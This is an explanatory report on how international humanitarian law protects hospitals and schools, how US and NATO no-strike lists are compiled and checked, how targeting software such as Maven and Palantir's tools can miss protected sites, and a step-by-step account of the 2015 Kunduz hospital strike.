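# Protected emblems, no-strike lists and failure modes in machine-assisted targeting

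## Which sites are protected, and how software enters a targeting decision

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what armed forces may attack and how. A protected site is a place or object that this law forbids attacking, such as a hospital, an ambulance, a museum or a school in civilian use. The first Geneva Convention protected hospitals in 1864, and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977 refined that protection and set the conditions under which it ends. Armed forces now choose many of their targets with the help of software that merges intelligence reports, proposes places to strike and predicts the damage. A hospital is safe from that process only if the people involved know that it is a hospital and the software has it recorded as one. The law requires the attacker to do what is feasible to find out whether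 a site is protected.

### The rules for every attack

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. Precaution is the duty to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the objective turns out not to be military. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's guide to choosing and striking targets, builds these principles into the whole process. It also warns that something may be labelled a "target" in the staff's paperwork without being lawful to attack.

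Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is a civilian object. *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026) treats this test as customary law, which means it also binds states outside the Protocol.

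### Special protection, ordinary protection and the emblem

A school has the same ordinary legal protection as a house or a shop, so nobody may attack it unless it becomes a military objective. Hospitals and other medical units also have special protection. According to Gillard (2026), a facility qualifies if it is organised for medical purposes and a party to the conflict has recognised and authorised it. A vehicle must be used exclusively for medical transport, under the control of a competent authority. Military and civilian hospitals both qualify. Parties to the conflict must "respect and protect" medical units, which Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL’s specific protection of hospitals*, read as two separate duties. Respect means not attacking a hospital, obstructing its work or putting it to military use. Protection means taking active steps to keep it running and safe,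 for instance from looters. Rao and Breitegger are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions.

A 1954 Hague Convention sets special rules for cultural property. Under NATO doctrine, which reflects those rules, forces may not direct hostile acts against such property unless military necessity imperatively requires it, and they should also spare its immediate surroundings. Additional Protocol I also covers relief actions and personnel, objects that the population needs to survive, and installations such as dams that contain dangerous forces.

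In practice, schools and hospitals differ in the attacker's duty to warn once fighters move in. If a school becomes a military objective, the attacker must warn the civilians only if military circumstances permit. For a hospital, Rao and Breitegger write, military necessity never excuses the attacker from giving a warning.

The distinctive emblem, a red cross, crescent or crystal on a white background, makes medical protection visible. According to Gillard's study, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, the protection itself comes from the law, nobody has a duty to display the emblem, and unmarked people and objects are protected too. Armies sometimes leave medical posts unmarked because a red cross would reveal camouflaged front-line units, and in certain recent conflicts medical organisations have also left their facilities unmarked. Article 44 of the First Geneva Convention,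 reproduced in ICRC's *Emblem*, reserves the emblem for medical units, personnel and material, apart from some uses by national Red Cross societies, so an ordinary school may not paint one on its roof. Using the emblem to falsely invite an enemy's trust in protected status, and then killing, injuring or capturing them, is perfidy, which is also prohibited. A visible emblem is a good reason for image-recognition software to stop, but because protected sites may be unmarked, the absence of one is no reason to go ahead.

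### How a medical unit loses protection

According to Rao and Breitegger, a medical unit loses its legal protection only if three conditions are all met. Someone must use the unit, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy". The other side must then give a warning, and must include a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate. Finally, the warning must go unheeded.

No treaty defines an "act harmful to the enemy". The ICRC's advisers list examples from state practice: firing from the hospital for reasons other than self-defence, sheltering able-bodied combatants there, storing arms, and running an observation post. The ICRC's *Medical facilities* (2025) also includes using a hospital's computers for offensive operations against enemy networks. The treaties do name some acts that do not end protection: staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their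 patients, sentries may guard the building, wounded soldiers may lie in the wards, and weapons taken from those soldiers may remain there until they are handed over. Each of these lawful acts could look military from above, as when a drone camera records armed sentries at a hospital gate.

The warning gives those misusing the site a chance to stop, in which case no military response may follow. It also gives staff time to move patients and the attacker a chance to discover that the allegation was wrong, which matters a good deal when the allegation came from a sensor or an old file.

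Jourdan argues that even after a warning goes unheeded, an attacker must show that the hospital has lost both its special and its ordinary protection, each under its own conditions. A hospital could lose only the first, because an act harmful to the enemy can be quite indirect. In Jourdan's example, hospital staff hand patients leaflets encouraging them to enlist. The hospital may then lose its special protection, but the act contributes too remotely to military action to make the building a military objective. The other side could search the hospital or seize material, but not bomb it. The ICRC, in its own commentary, finds it hard to imagine a harmful act that would leave a hospital outside the definition of a military objective, so such cases may well be rare. More important for targeting staff, a hospital that does meet the definition is still off limits until a warning has gone unheeded.

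NATO members disagree about the status of mixed-use sites. Under the alliance's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post but still treats patients keeps its protected status and counts as "dual use". The United States entered a reservation against this passage because it holds that an object either is a military objective or is not. In its view, a hospital in military use keeps its medical function but loses its protected status. Otherwise, it argues, an enemy could shield a headquarters by placing it beside a ward. The same "dual use" label in a shared database can therefore mean "protected" to one ally and "open to attack, subject to the other rules" to another.

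Rao and Breitegger argue that a hospital regains its protection when the misuse ends, though the enemy may ask for more proof if the misuse has been repeated. The reliability of an entry that records a loss of protection therefore depends on how recent it is.

### Doubt about civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, dwellings and schools. If it is doubtful whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

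Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, points out that the presumption for objects covers only their present use, not their location or intended purpose, and applies only when there is doubt. Britain has narrowed it further by requiring "substantial doubt".

For years the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, denied that any such legal presumption existed. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians. In 2021 the United States repeated the objection in a reservation to NATO's doctrine, which contains the presumption.

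On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its earlier refusal to recognize a presumption of protected status. Under its revised Law of War Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. The official announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes this as a legal duty. The earlier position still appears in writing about US practice and in the NATO reservation.

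Commentators disagree about how much the revision changed. Nasu and Watts, who dislike it, think it goes further than the Protocol, because US commanders must now start from the presumption in every case, not only in doubtful ones. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, expects a smaller effect. The evidence needed to justify an attack seems to be the same as before, and any benefit comes from where the decision-maker begins. The manual sets no fixed level of certainty. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the value of the attack, and Voss doubts that anyone can put numbers on these. If a program reports 85 per cent confidence that a building is military, there is therefore no legal threshold to compare that figure with.

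The presumption also gives way to information that a site is military, which can include a database entry. If the entry is ten years out of date, the presumption may fall without anyone doubting that the site is military. The 2023 revision's new section on feasible precautions to verify targets is more useful against that kind of error. Its examples include observing the target with surveillance aircraft and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals.

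### What binds the United States

Most of the rules above bind US forces independently of the Protocol. The United States is a party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which give hospitals special protection and contain the warning requirement. Customary law defines military objectives and bans attacks on anything else. In 1999 the United States also ratified an amended protocol on mines and booby traps, which includes the presumption for schools, houses and places of worship almost word for word, but only for those weapons.

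For all other weapons, the duties to presume civilian status and to verify rest on the Pentagon's own reading of the law. That reading governs military lawyers and planners, but the general counsel's statement, published as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, says it does not necessarily represent the views of the whole US government. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law contains the presumption.

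### One target, from detection to firing

An imaginary two-storey building has antennas on the roof, and vehicles arrive there at night. A clinic stands one street away. NATO's doctrine and published accounts of the software give a fair picture of what would happen to the building next.

**Detection.** Surveillance, much of it carried out by software, picks out the building as an object of interest. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, recounts that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, used computer vision to sort through drone footage for possible militant hideouts. At this point the building's location and appearance are known, but no one has checked its legal status.

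Target nomination is the proposal of a person, place or object for attack. Analysts write up the proposed target under five headings: identification, location, function, significance and description. A nation or a subordinate command then submits it for inclusion on a list of candidate targets. (NATO uses the term "target nomination list" only for a later list of targets that have already been validated.) The function heading matters most for protected sites, because whether it reads "clinic" or "command post" affects every later step. Software can rank the candidates. It also performs data fusion, merging records and sensor reports from several sources into one picture, so a recent satellite image and an old database entry may appear on screen as a single record.

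**Vetting.** Intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind the nomination. Operations staff, supported by a legal adviser, then validate the target, which includes checking it against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and the law. The building may end up on the target list, on a restricted list that limits how or when forces may strike it, or on the no-strike list, the military database of places that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status. NATO asks for positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty about both function and location. A stale record can give the right location but the wrong function. Software can instantly bring up the file and compare its coordinates with the no-strike list, but this check protects only the sites on that list.

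**Damage estimation.** If the building really is a command post, the clinic becomes the main concern. Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and protected sites near a target. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts model different weapons, angles and times of attack. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* describes machine-learning tools that combine population density, the location of critical infrastructure and impact scenarios to estimate probable effects. If a clinic is missing from the data, the estimate leaves it out but looks just as precise. NATO states that the method should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it.

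**Approval.** The commander approves a prioritised list, which serves as a formal order to engage. Staff must record the decision and the advice behind it. Software can send the request up the chain of command and display the options.

**Firing.** Units receive their orders, and software may recommend which unit should strike, with what munition and from what direction. The duty to cancel an attack applies until the last moment, so a pilot or drone operator who sees patients at a building's door must stop the attack. Afterwards, the software can process the damage reports and produce the next target list.

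This is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that planners know about in advance. In what NATO calls dynamic targeting, staff handle a target within the current operating period, usually 24 hours. If the target is unexpected, they must also develop, validate and prioritise it in that time.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and Maven

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information for a human who decides on an attack. An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and engages targets after activation without a further human decision. The boundary is contested, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement on what the term "autonomous weapons" covers. The distinction still matters for protected sites because only the machine can recognize a hospital after an autonomous weapon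 is launched, whereas with decision support several people have a chance to notice that a hospital has been wrongly targeted. Geairon describes decision-support systems as operating before the use of force, where they change the information behind a decision without making it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, accept that humans remain in the process but argue that speed and volume increasingly reduce them to approving what the system proposes.

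The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is made by the American company Palantir. By Klare's account it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, replacing what a Pentagon official described as eight or nine separate systems. Users can generate target lists by category, rank them, and choose a strike package by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024 it has also incorporated large language models, first Anthropic's Claude and more recently, according to Woodcock and Dorsey, xAI's Grok. NATO bought a version in 2025. US forces used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, in which, by the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One of the places hit was a school in Minab. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper,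 said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is unclear how, and how far, US forces relied on Maven, so its published features don't show how staff used it.

### Four ways for protected status to reach a decision

Information about the clinic in the example can enter this process in four ways. First, someone may have entered its coordinates and function in a no-strike database, and staff or software check each nomination against it. Second, an analyst or a recognition model may see in an image an emblem on the roof, ambulances in the yard or, at a school, a playground. Third, the clinic may transmit a signal. Annex I to Additional Protocol I, printed in ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), already provides for light signals,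 radio signals and electronic identification, which a machine can receive without interpreting a picture. Fourth, a liaison officer may have visited the clinic, an aid agency may have telephoned, or an analyst may remember that the building changed hands, but the person who knows this has to hear of the nomination before the weapon is launched.

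## How a no-strike list is built, updated and checked

The clinic in the earlier example will appear on a no-strike list only if someone reports it, an analyst files it under the right function and coordinates, and a commander approves the list. The most detailed public account of these steps is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). Versions C and D have since replaced it. Defense Daily describes version C as classified, and the Pentagon has not published the text of version D, which dates from 2021. The 2015 text is therefore a guide to how the process is designed, but some of its rules may have changed.

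### Reporting a site

Each list belongs to a geographic combatant command, the US headquarters for a region such as the Middle East. The command should appoint one No-Strike Coordinator and must keep the list in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a national intelligence database that also holds records of military targets. Commands must keep lists for the areas where they are operating and for countries that appear in certain standing plans. The first version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), allows commands to keep lists for other countries but does not guarantee equally detailed records. If war breaks out unexpectedly in one of those countries, the command may therefore start with a poorer list.

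Military units, intelligence agencies, civilian departments and allies should report the protected sites they know of. A good report gives the site's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, its perimeter, the number of people who work there and, if known, their working hours. A division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, then maintains the data on schools, religious and cultural sites and humanitarian facilities, while the agency's National Center for Medical Intelligence handles hospitals and clinics.

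Analysts cannot describe every building in a country at once. If they already have a target list, they use it to decide where to look first for protected sites. If they have neither a target list nor a designated search area, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, other cities in order of population, and finally villages. Starting from the target list makes sense as long as the list grows slowly, but at the pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran, new targets can easily appear next to buildings that nobody has yet described.

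### Categories and function codes

An analyst gives each site a five-digit function code, such as 43410 for a hospital, 43420 for a clinic or 49610 for an ordinary primary or secondary school. The codes fall into fourteen groups, which the instruction sorts into two categories by sensitivity.

| Category | Sites |
|---|---|
| I (most sensitive) | Embassies and other diplomatic property; religious, cultural and historical sites and cemeteries; premises of international and non-governmental organisations; civilian and military medical facilities; non-military schools, universities and day-care centres; civilian refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; plants that could release toxic substances; dams and dikes that could flood civilian areas; facilities that support human space flight |
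| II (less sensitive) | Civilian housing and hotels; stadiums, theatres, parks, markets and other meeting places; public utilities, fire and police stations, public transport and banks; food processing and storage |

The medical group includes military hospitals, but the education group leaves out military schools, which matches the legal difference between special and ordinary protection. Under the general test for listing, an object must not contribute effectively to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I refers only to military action, so the American wording could keep an industry off the list merely because it helps to pay for the war.

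Staff generate a first list by querying the database for every record with a core code. These codes cover medical facilities, schools, refugee camps, religious and cultural sites, dams, water supply and several other groups. Homes, hotels and markets are outside the core set, so they appear on the list only if the command adds them. They remain civilian objects, and analysts must still count them when they estimate collateral damage.

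The query selects sites by their codes, so if the database records a school as a military site, as it did in Minab, the query does not return it. An analyst cannot see the omission from the list alone, because neither a wrongly coded school nor an empty field appears on it.

For each site, the list must show at least a country code, an identification number, a suffix where one applies, the record's status, the function code, the name, a coordinate and the method used to obtain it. The list need not show a building's outline, but the 2015 instruction requires the database to hold a centre and corner points for every facility. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a stored outline only "ideally". Coordinates from imagery with a resolution of five or ten metres are too inaccurate for automated damage estimation, and analysts should use them only to start looking for the building on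 better images.

### Verification, approval and distribution

The DIA checks records for mistakes that are common in large databases. Coordinates may mark the centre of a city instead of the building. One site may have several names or numbers, a name may not match its number, and the function code may be wrong. The regional command compares the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes, to make sure no entry is on both.

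A clinic on an army base complicates this comparison. The base goes on the target list and the clinic on the no-strike list, but the two may share an identification number. Their records then differ only in function code, suffix and often name, so software that matches records by number alone could treat the clinic as part of the base. Staff must assume that such a building serves its protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise.

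If a newly reported site is in danger, the command may add it to the list before verification is complete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this prudent, and it is sensible because delaying the attacker with a mistaken entry is less serious than the patient deaths that a missing entry can cause.

Old entries get less attention than new ones. The instruction calls for frequent, routine reviews but also lets commands limit later reviews to additions and deletions, on the grounds that staff have already verified the original entries. A school that opened after the first review, in a building whose description was once correct but is now outdated, could go unnoticed for years.

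The regional commander approves the list, normally after consulting military lawyers, civil affairs staff, other government agencies and coalition partners. Subordinate commanders must then pass it down to every level. Most units receive it through the MIDB, but allies and units without a connection get it by e-mail, web posting or military message, so they may have an older copy. According to the instruction, delays increase the risk of unintended harm. An accurate entry does not protect a site if it never reaches the people firing, as happened in 2015 when US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz that was on the list.

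### When staff want to strike a listed site

Staff must check each target, whether planned or appearing at short notice, against the latest no-strike list before an attack. If the target is on the list, the command has to change the target's status before the attack.

The commander uses current intelligence to decide what the site's main function is and whether it has lost its protection. Analysts then create a second database record with a "hostile" function code, alongside the original protected one. For a site in mixed civilian and military use, they add a remark instead. The command moves the site from the no-strike list to a target list and records the time and reason. Unless a higher authority decides otherwise, only the regional commander or a designated representative may make the change. Some sensitive targets also need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

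Forces may strike a site on the no-strike list without first moving it to a target list if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from the site. Forces are also most likely to misidentify the source of fire, or confuse one building with another, in these situations.

The law also requires a warning for hospitals, as described earlier. The instruction quotes that rule in a footnote to its general guidance but omits it from the steps for changing a site's status. A program that followed those steps literally could show a complete, approved change of status for a hospital that nobody had warned.

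Once a protected site has been put to military use, the rules favour its military record over its protected one. They recommend periodic reviews, and if the site shows no sign of returning to its original use after 12 months, commands should have the protected record removed from the database. This leaves only the military target, although analysts should keep the deleted entry under review. A year without any sign of lessons at an occupied school may mean that the fighters stayed, but they may also have left after a few weeks without anyone checking.

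The time limit for imagery is stricter. Images used in a collateral damage estimate should be at most 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no change nearby. A footnote states that this limit is not a standard for refreshing the database. An analyst can therefore comply while comparing last month's image with a ten-year-old description. The image may well show that the description is wrong, but only if the analyst checks the building's use as well as its position.

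### Restricted targets

Restricted targets, unlike the sites on a no-strike list, are lawful military targets. Commanders may limit strikes on them, for instance to keep listening to a headquarters' communications or to avoid polluting a river. Each entry on the restricted target list names the restriction, the reason for it and the authority that can approve a strike. NATO doctrine also calls for each entry to state how long the restriction lasts.

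The US instruction requires commands to keep the restricted target list separate from the no-strike list. If a map shows entries from both lists as the same red area, users may learn that they can strike any red area once the right officer agrees. That is true of a restricted headquarters, but a hospital stays protected even if an officer agrees to the strike, unless the legal conditions for loss of protection are met.

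### NATO's list and the national reservations

NATO's procedure resembles the American one. The alliance draws the first entries for its no-strike list from an integrated database that derives mainly from the MIDB, so errors in the American data can reach allied planners too. Control of the list is more political, because the North Atlantic Council, in which all member governments sit, designates protected entities for reasons of law or policy. SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters, runs the process, and the commander of the operation normally owns the list.

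If the Council or the Supreme Allied Commander puts a site on the list, the commander decides who must approve its removal before an attack. NATO gives schools as an example, because most members have endorsed the 2015 Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment to protect education in wartime. Policy can thus give a school on a NATO list additional protection.

In its reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's doctrine, Germany wanted it to be "crystal clear" that not every attack on a listed site breaks the law, since a site may be listed for policy reasons alone. The 2021 edition is compatible with this view. It states that striking a listed site "may violate" the law, an agreement, alliance policy or the rules of engagement, depending on why the site was listed. The minimum fields of an American list do not include that reason, so a user may be unable to tell which kind of rule an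 attack would break.

In 2021 Germany objected to a different passage, on dual-use sites, on the grounds that a dual-use facility is by definition a military objective and has lost its protection from attack. This is close to the position in the American reservation.

### Coordinates from aid organisations

An aid organisation usually knows better than any analyst where its clinics are, but it has no access to the MIDB. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commands can expect such information to arrive by fax, telephone, e-mail or personal visit. A coordinator then has to enter it in the database.

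In some wars the United Nations has organised the exchange through humanitarian notification systems, also called deconfliction systems. An organisation submits the name, function and coordinates of a fixed site, or the route, timing and vehicles of a convoy, and an intermediary forwards them to the warring parties. The site is legally protected even without notification, but notifying the attacker makes it harder for the attacker to plead ignorance later.

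In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office began forwarding coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition in 2014. Attacks on notified hospitals continued. A UN board of inquiry examined several incidents in the north-west and in 2020 found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out some of them. Many medical workers came to fear that the coordinates were helping attackers find them. Russia withdrew from the arrangement in June 2020. Notification cannot protect a hospital from a party willing to attack it, and sharing its location may then even be dangerous.

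In the best-known failure in Gaza, Israeli drone strikes killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024. The charity had coordinated its convoy's movements with the Israeli military, but those directing the strike still mistook the vehicles for a target. Israel called the strike a grave mistake, attributed it to misidentification and errors of judgement, and dismissed two officers.

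In both places, organisations have used notification to arrange convoys and evacuations. After an attack, the record of a notification also helps investigators establish what the attacker had received. The number of attacks notification has prevented is unknown, because a strike that planners drop rarely leaves a public trace.

### Palantir's Collateral Concern Check

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the Collateral Concern Check Framework, a tool that compares proposed targets with the no-strike list. Palantir showed the tool at an AI exhibition in Washington. It performs a radial search, which checks every listed site within a chosen distance of the proposed target. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, told the magazine that the tool works with whichever data sets the customer wants. The global no-strike list is always one of them.

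The customer also chooses the radius and the number of checks during targeting, and these settings strongly affect whether the tool finds a hospital. A radius that suits a small missile may be too short for a large bomb. If a coordinator adds a clinic to the list the day after nomination, the tool can find it only with a later check, such as one just before firing. Two units with the same software may therefore get different results for the same building.

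No-strike data can be out of date, as the magazine points out, so Palantir sees potential in adding more recent sources, such as mobile-phone locations, social media posts, and photographs or videos from non-governmental organisations. Much of this material consists of documents and images that staff would not have time to search by hand. Palantir's Target Workbench application, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI functions that scan such sources for signs of civilians, including people who are in an area only briefly. Users confirm or reject each finding, and later checks can use the confirmed ones. An older brochure, Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), advertises links to no-strike lists and alerts about the age of intelligence.

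An age alert is useful because it can prompt someone to look again, but it does not supply the missing fact. Extra sources also introduce errors, because a phone that is switched off leaves no trace and a social media photograph may be old. Neither the article nor the brochure gives a miss rate (the share of protected sites that the system fails to recognise). They also do not specify whether a hit only produces a warning or stops the nomination until someone overrides it.

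Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told the magazine that he welcomes such tools but does not expect them to apply in a war with China, where targets would number in the thousands or tens of thousands a day and the enemy's leaders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. He is probably right about the bunkers, but he also expects strikes on infrastructure, much of which is in cities. A defence official quoted anonymously in the same article thought that speed would put civilians at much higher risk. The automated comparison is easy to repeat for thousands of targets, but keeping the records correct and having someone examine the matches does not scale so well.

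### One hospital, two records and two radii

A radial search can miss a correctly listed building because of how the database stores its position. In this invented example, a hospital covers a rectangle that runs from 120 to 360 metres east and from 50 to 150 metres north of the proposed target.

If the database stores the hospital as a single point at its centre, (240, 100), the distance from the target is √(240² + 100²), or 260 metres. If it stores the outline instead, the distance is measured to the nearest part of the building, the south-western corner at (120, 50), and is √(120² + 50²), or 130 metres.

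| Search radius | Hospital stored as a point (260 m away) | Hospital stored as an outline (130 m away) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | Missed | Found |
| 300 m | Found | Found |

If the list records a hospital as a single point and that point is outside the 150-metre search radius, software working as configured will report no hospital, even though one corner of the building is 20 metres inside the circle.

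Because of the same weakness, a search can miss a hospital that is itself the target. Suppose analysts mistake the north-eastern end of the building for a separate structure and propose a strike at (350, 140). The stored point is √(110² + 40²) ≈ 117 metres away. A search with a radius of 100 metres finds nothing, even though the aim point is inside the hospital.

A user who has only points can compensate by searching a wider area. The farthest corner of this hospital is 130 metres from its centre, so adding 130 metres to the intended radius guarantees that the search finds the stored point whenever any part of the building is within range. In the first case, the radius becomes 280 metres, which is enough. But the wider circle covers about three and a half times as much ground, and in a dense city it will return many sites that the weapon could not affect. Users who see mostly irrelevant hits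 may start to dismiss them. Storing outlines avoids this trade-off, but drawing them takes analysts more work.

Outlines do not help if the record is wrong in other ways. If somebody entered the city centre, 1,500 metres from the target, as the hospital's location, both searches miss the hospital. If the record has a military function code, a query of the no-strike list misses the hospital at any radius. Published descriptions of Palantir's tool do not specify whether it measures to points or outlines, so the example shows a general hazard of radial searches, not a known fault in that product.

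### New, temporary and moving sites

Even a carefully maintained list always omits some protected sites. A newly opened clinic is missing until someone reports it and a coordinator enters it. Adding sites before verifying them shortens this delay, but only the part after the report arrives.

An entry for a temporary site can also outlast the site. A field hospital may move after two weeks, leaving its old entry to protect an empty lot while its new location has none. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage those who supply a building's outline to add how long they expect the occupants to stay, though in war that is often a guess. If families shelter in a warehouse, its record may not show that they are there, because its function code still describes a warehouse.

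If analysts see tents in the target area, the instruction requires them to include the tents in the collateral damage estimate. When they cannot establish how many people are there, they must use a standard population density for a poor rural settlement. This protects a camp that is visible in a recent image, but the estimate leaves out tents that are under trees or went up after the image was taken.

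The list is least suited to vehicles. Its automated procedures apply to records with fixed geographic coordinates, and its two sensitivity categories apply only to facilities. An ambulance leaves any recorded position within seconds. The organisers of a relief convoy can announce its route and timetable, but if a roadblock or burst tyre delays it, the people watching the road have to recognise it from its markings, a signal or a telephone call.

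## The Kunduz hospital strike, step by step

On 3 October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also known as Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital, which was a fixed building with a correct entry on the no-strike list. Machine learning played no part in the attack. The crew chose the building using the aircraft's sensors and a description received over the radio.

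Most of the public evidence comes from the US military and the charity MSF. A US military team under Major General William Hickman interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of documents, many of them classified. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* is the public digest of the team's findings. MSF's review, MSF (2015), draws on staff debriefings, e-mails, phone records and satellite images. In these accounts, the military and MSF agree that the hospital was working as a hospital and that the military had its location. They disagree about how long the firing lasted, and MSF disputes the military's legal conclusion.

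### What US officials knew beforehand

MSF had opened the trauma centre in 2011 after the Afghan government, the Taliban and the foreign forces agreed to respect it and to keep weapons out. On 28 September 2015 heavy fighting broke out in the city, and that evening two Taliban fighters came to the gate to tell the staff that their forces controlled the area. Until then, most of the wounded fighters in the wards had been government soldiers and police. That week most were Taliban, but treating them did not affect the hospital's protection.

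On 29 September MSF e-mailed the hospital's coordinates to the Pentagon, the US Army in Kabul and the Afghan interior and defence ministries. Both American recipients confirmed receipt and assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates on. A UN intermediary also sent them to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan. MSF supplied two points about 38 metres apart, one for the main building and one for an office building. US Central Command confirms that the coordinates were correct and in the no-strike database.

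Two days later a US government official in Washington asked MSF whether a large number of Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital. MSF answered that it was full of patients, including wounded Taliban. So at least one official in Washington was thinking about the hospital shortly before the attack, but the investigators found that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew they were attacking it.

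On 2 October the staff laid two MSF flags on the roof, in addition to one at the entrance. Its generator made the hospital one of the few buildings in the city with full electricity that night. The US investigators found no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that the crew could readily see in the dark. The presence of the flags is consistent with this finding, because an MSF flag is not a distinctive emblem.

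### From take-off to the first shell

The aircraft was an AC-130U gunship, which circles its target and fires cannons from its side. It was supporting US special forces, who were helping Afghan troops. According to *Centcom Commander*, a Pentagon news report (Garamone, 2016), the soldiers on the ground were tired after days of fighting and short of supplies, so the gunship took off 69 minutes earlier than planned. The crew therefore left without a full briefing or the locations of no-strike sites. They could still have received the information in flight, but the satellite radio failed on the way to Kunduz.

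Soon after the gunship arrived, someone fired a surface-to-air missile at it. The crew moved several miles from the city centre and there received the coordinates of the intended target, a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital.

Those coordinates were correct. Afghan forces had given them to the US special forces commander on the ground, who sent them to the gunship through a joint terminal attack controller, the person who guides aircraft onto targets. KPBS's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR, gives the investigators' account of what happened next. Because the aircraft was so far away, its targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew then looked for a building that matched the Afghan forces' description and found the hospital.

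*Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the account of General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan. He said the crew had picked the large building closest to the field. A crew member operating a television sensor warned that the target might be wrong and suggested another building. The crew and the controller tried several times to settle the matter, but the weapons ended up aimed at the hospital again. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the targeting system corrected itself and showed the intended building, but Campbell said the crew "remained fixated on the physical description".

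The crew's view of the hospital seemed to support their mistake. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, told reporters that the ground commander's description of activity at the Taliban building closely matched the scene at the hospital, with about the same number of people in about the same places outside. Nobody was shooting from the hospital, but Votel said that sensors often fail to show hostile fire and that the enemy had learned to stay out of sight. On that reasoning, the absence of fighting was not evidence that the crew had the wrong building, even though the presence of people outside was treated as evidence that they had the right one.

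The ground commander could not correct the error, because he could not tell the hospital from the intended building and relied mainly on information from his Afghan partners. Campbell added that this commander lacked the authority to direct the attack in those circumstances. The US had first said that American troops were under threat. Burns reported for the Associated Press in *Afghans requested U.S. airstrike that hit hospital, U.S. commander says* that Campbell corrected this two days after the attack, saying Afghan forces had reported Taliban fire and asked for the strike.

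The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 shells. They struck the main building, where two of the three operating theatres were in use, and left the rest of the compound relatively undamaged. MSF staff recall that the intensive care unit was the first room hit. The hospital held 105 patients at the time, including about 20 wounded Taliban and three or four wounded government fighters. The MSF coordinator had walked round the compound about an hour before the strike and found it calm, with no armed people inside. Votel confirmed that US forces had received no fire from the hospital and that investigators had not found insurgents using it as a base.

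### The message to Bagram

One minute before firing, the crew sent their operational headquarters at Bagram air base the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which were the hospital's. Staff there did not realise that the coordinates were on the no-strike list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on Campbell's briefing.

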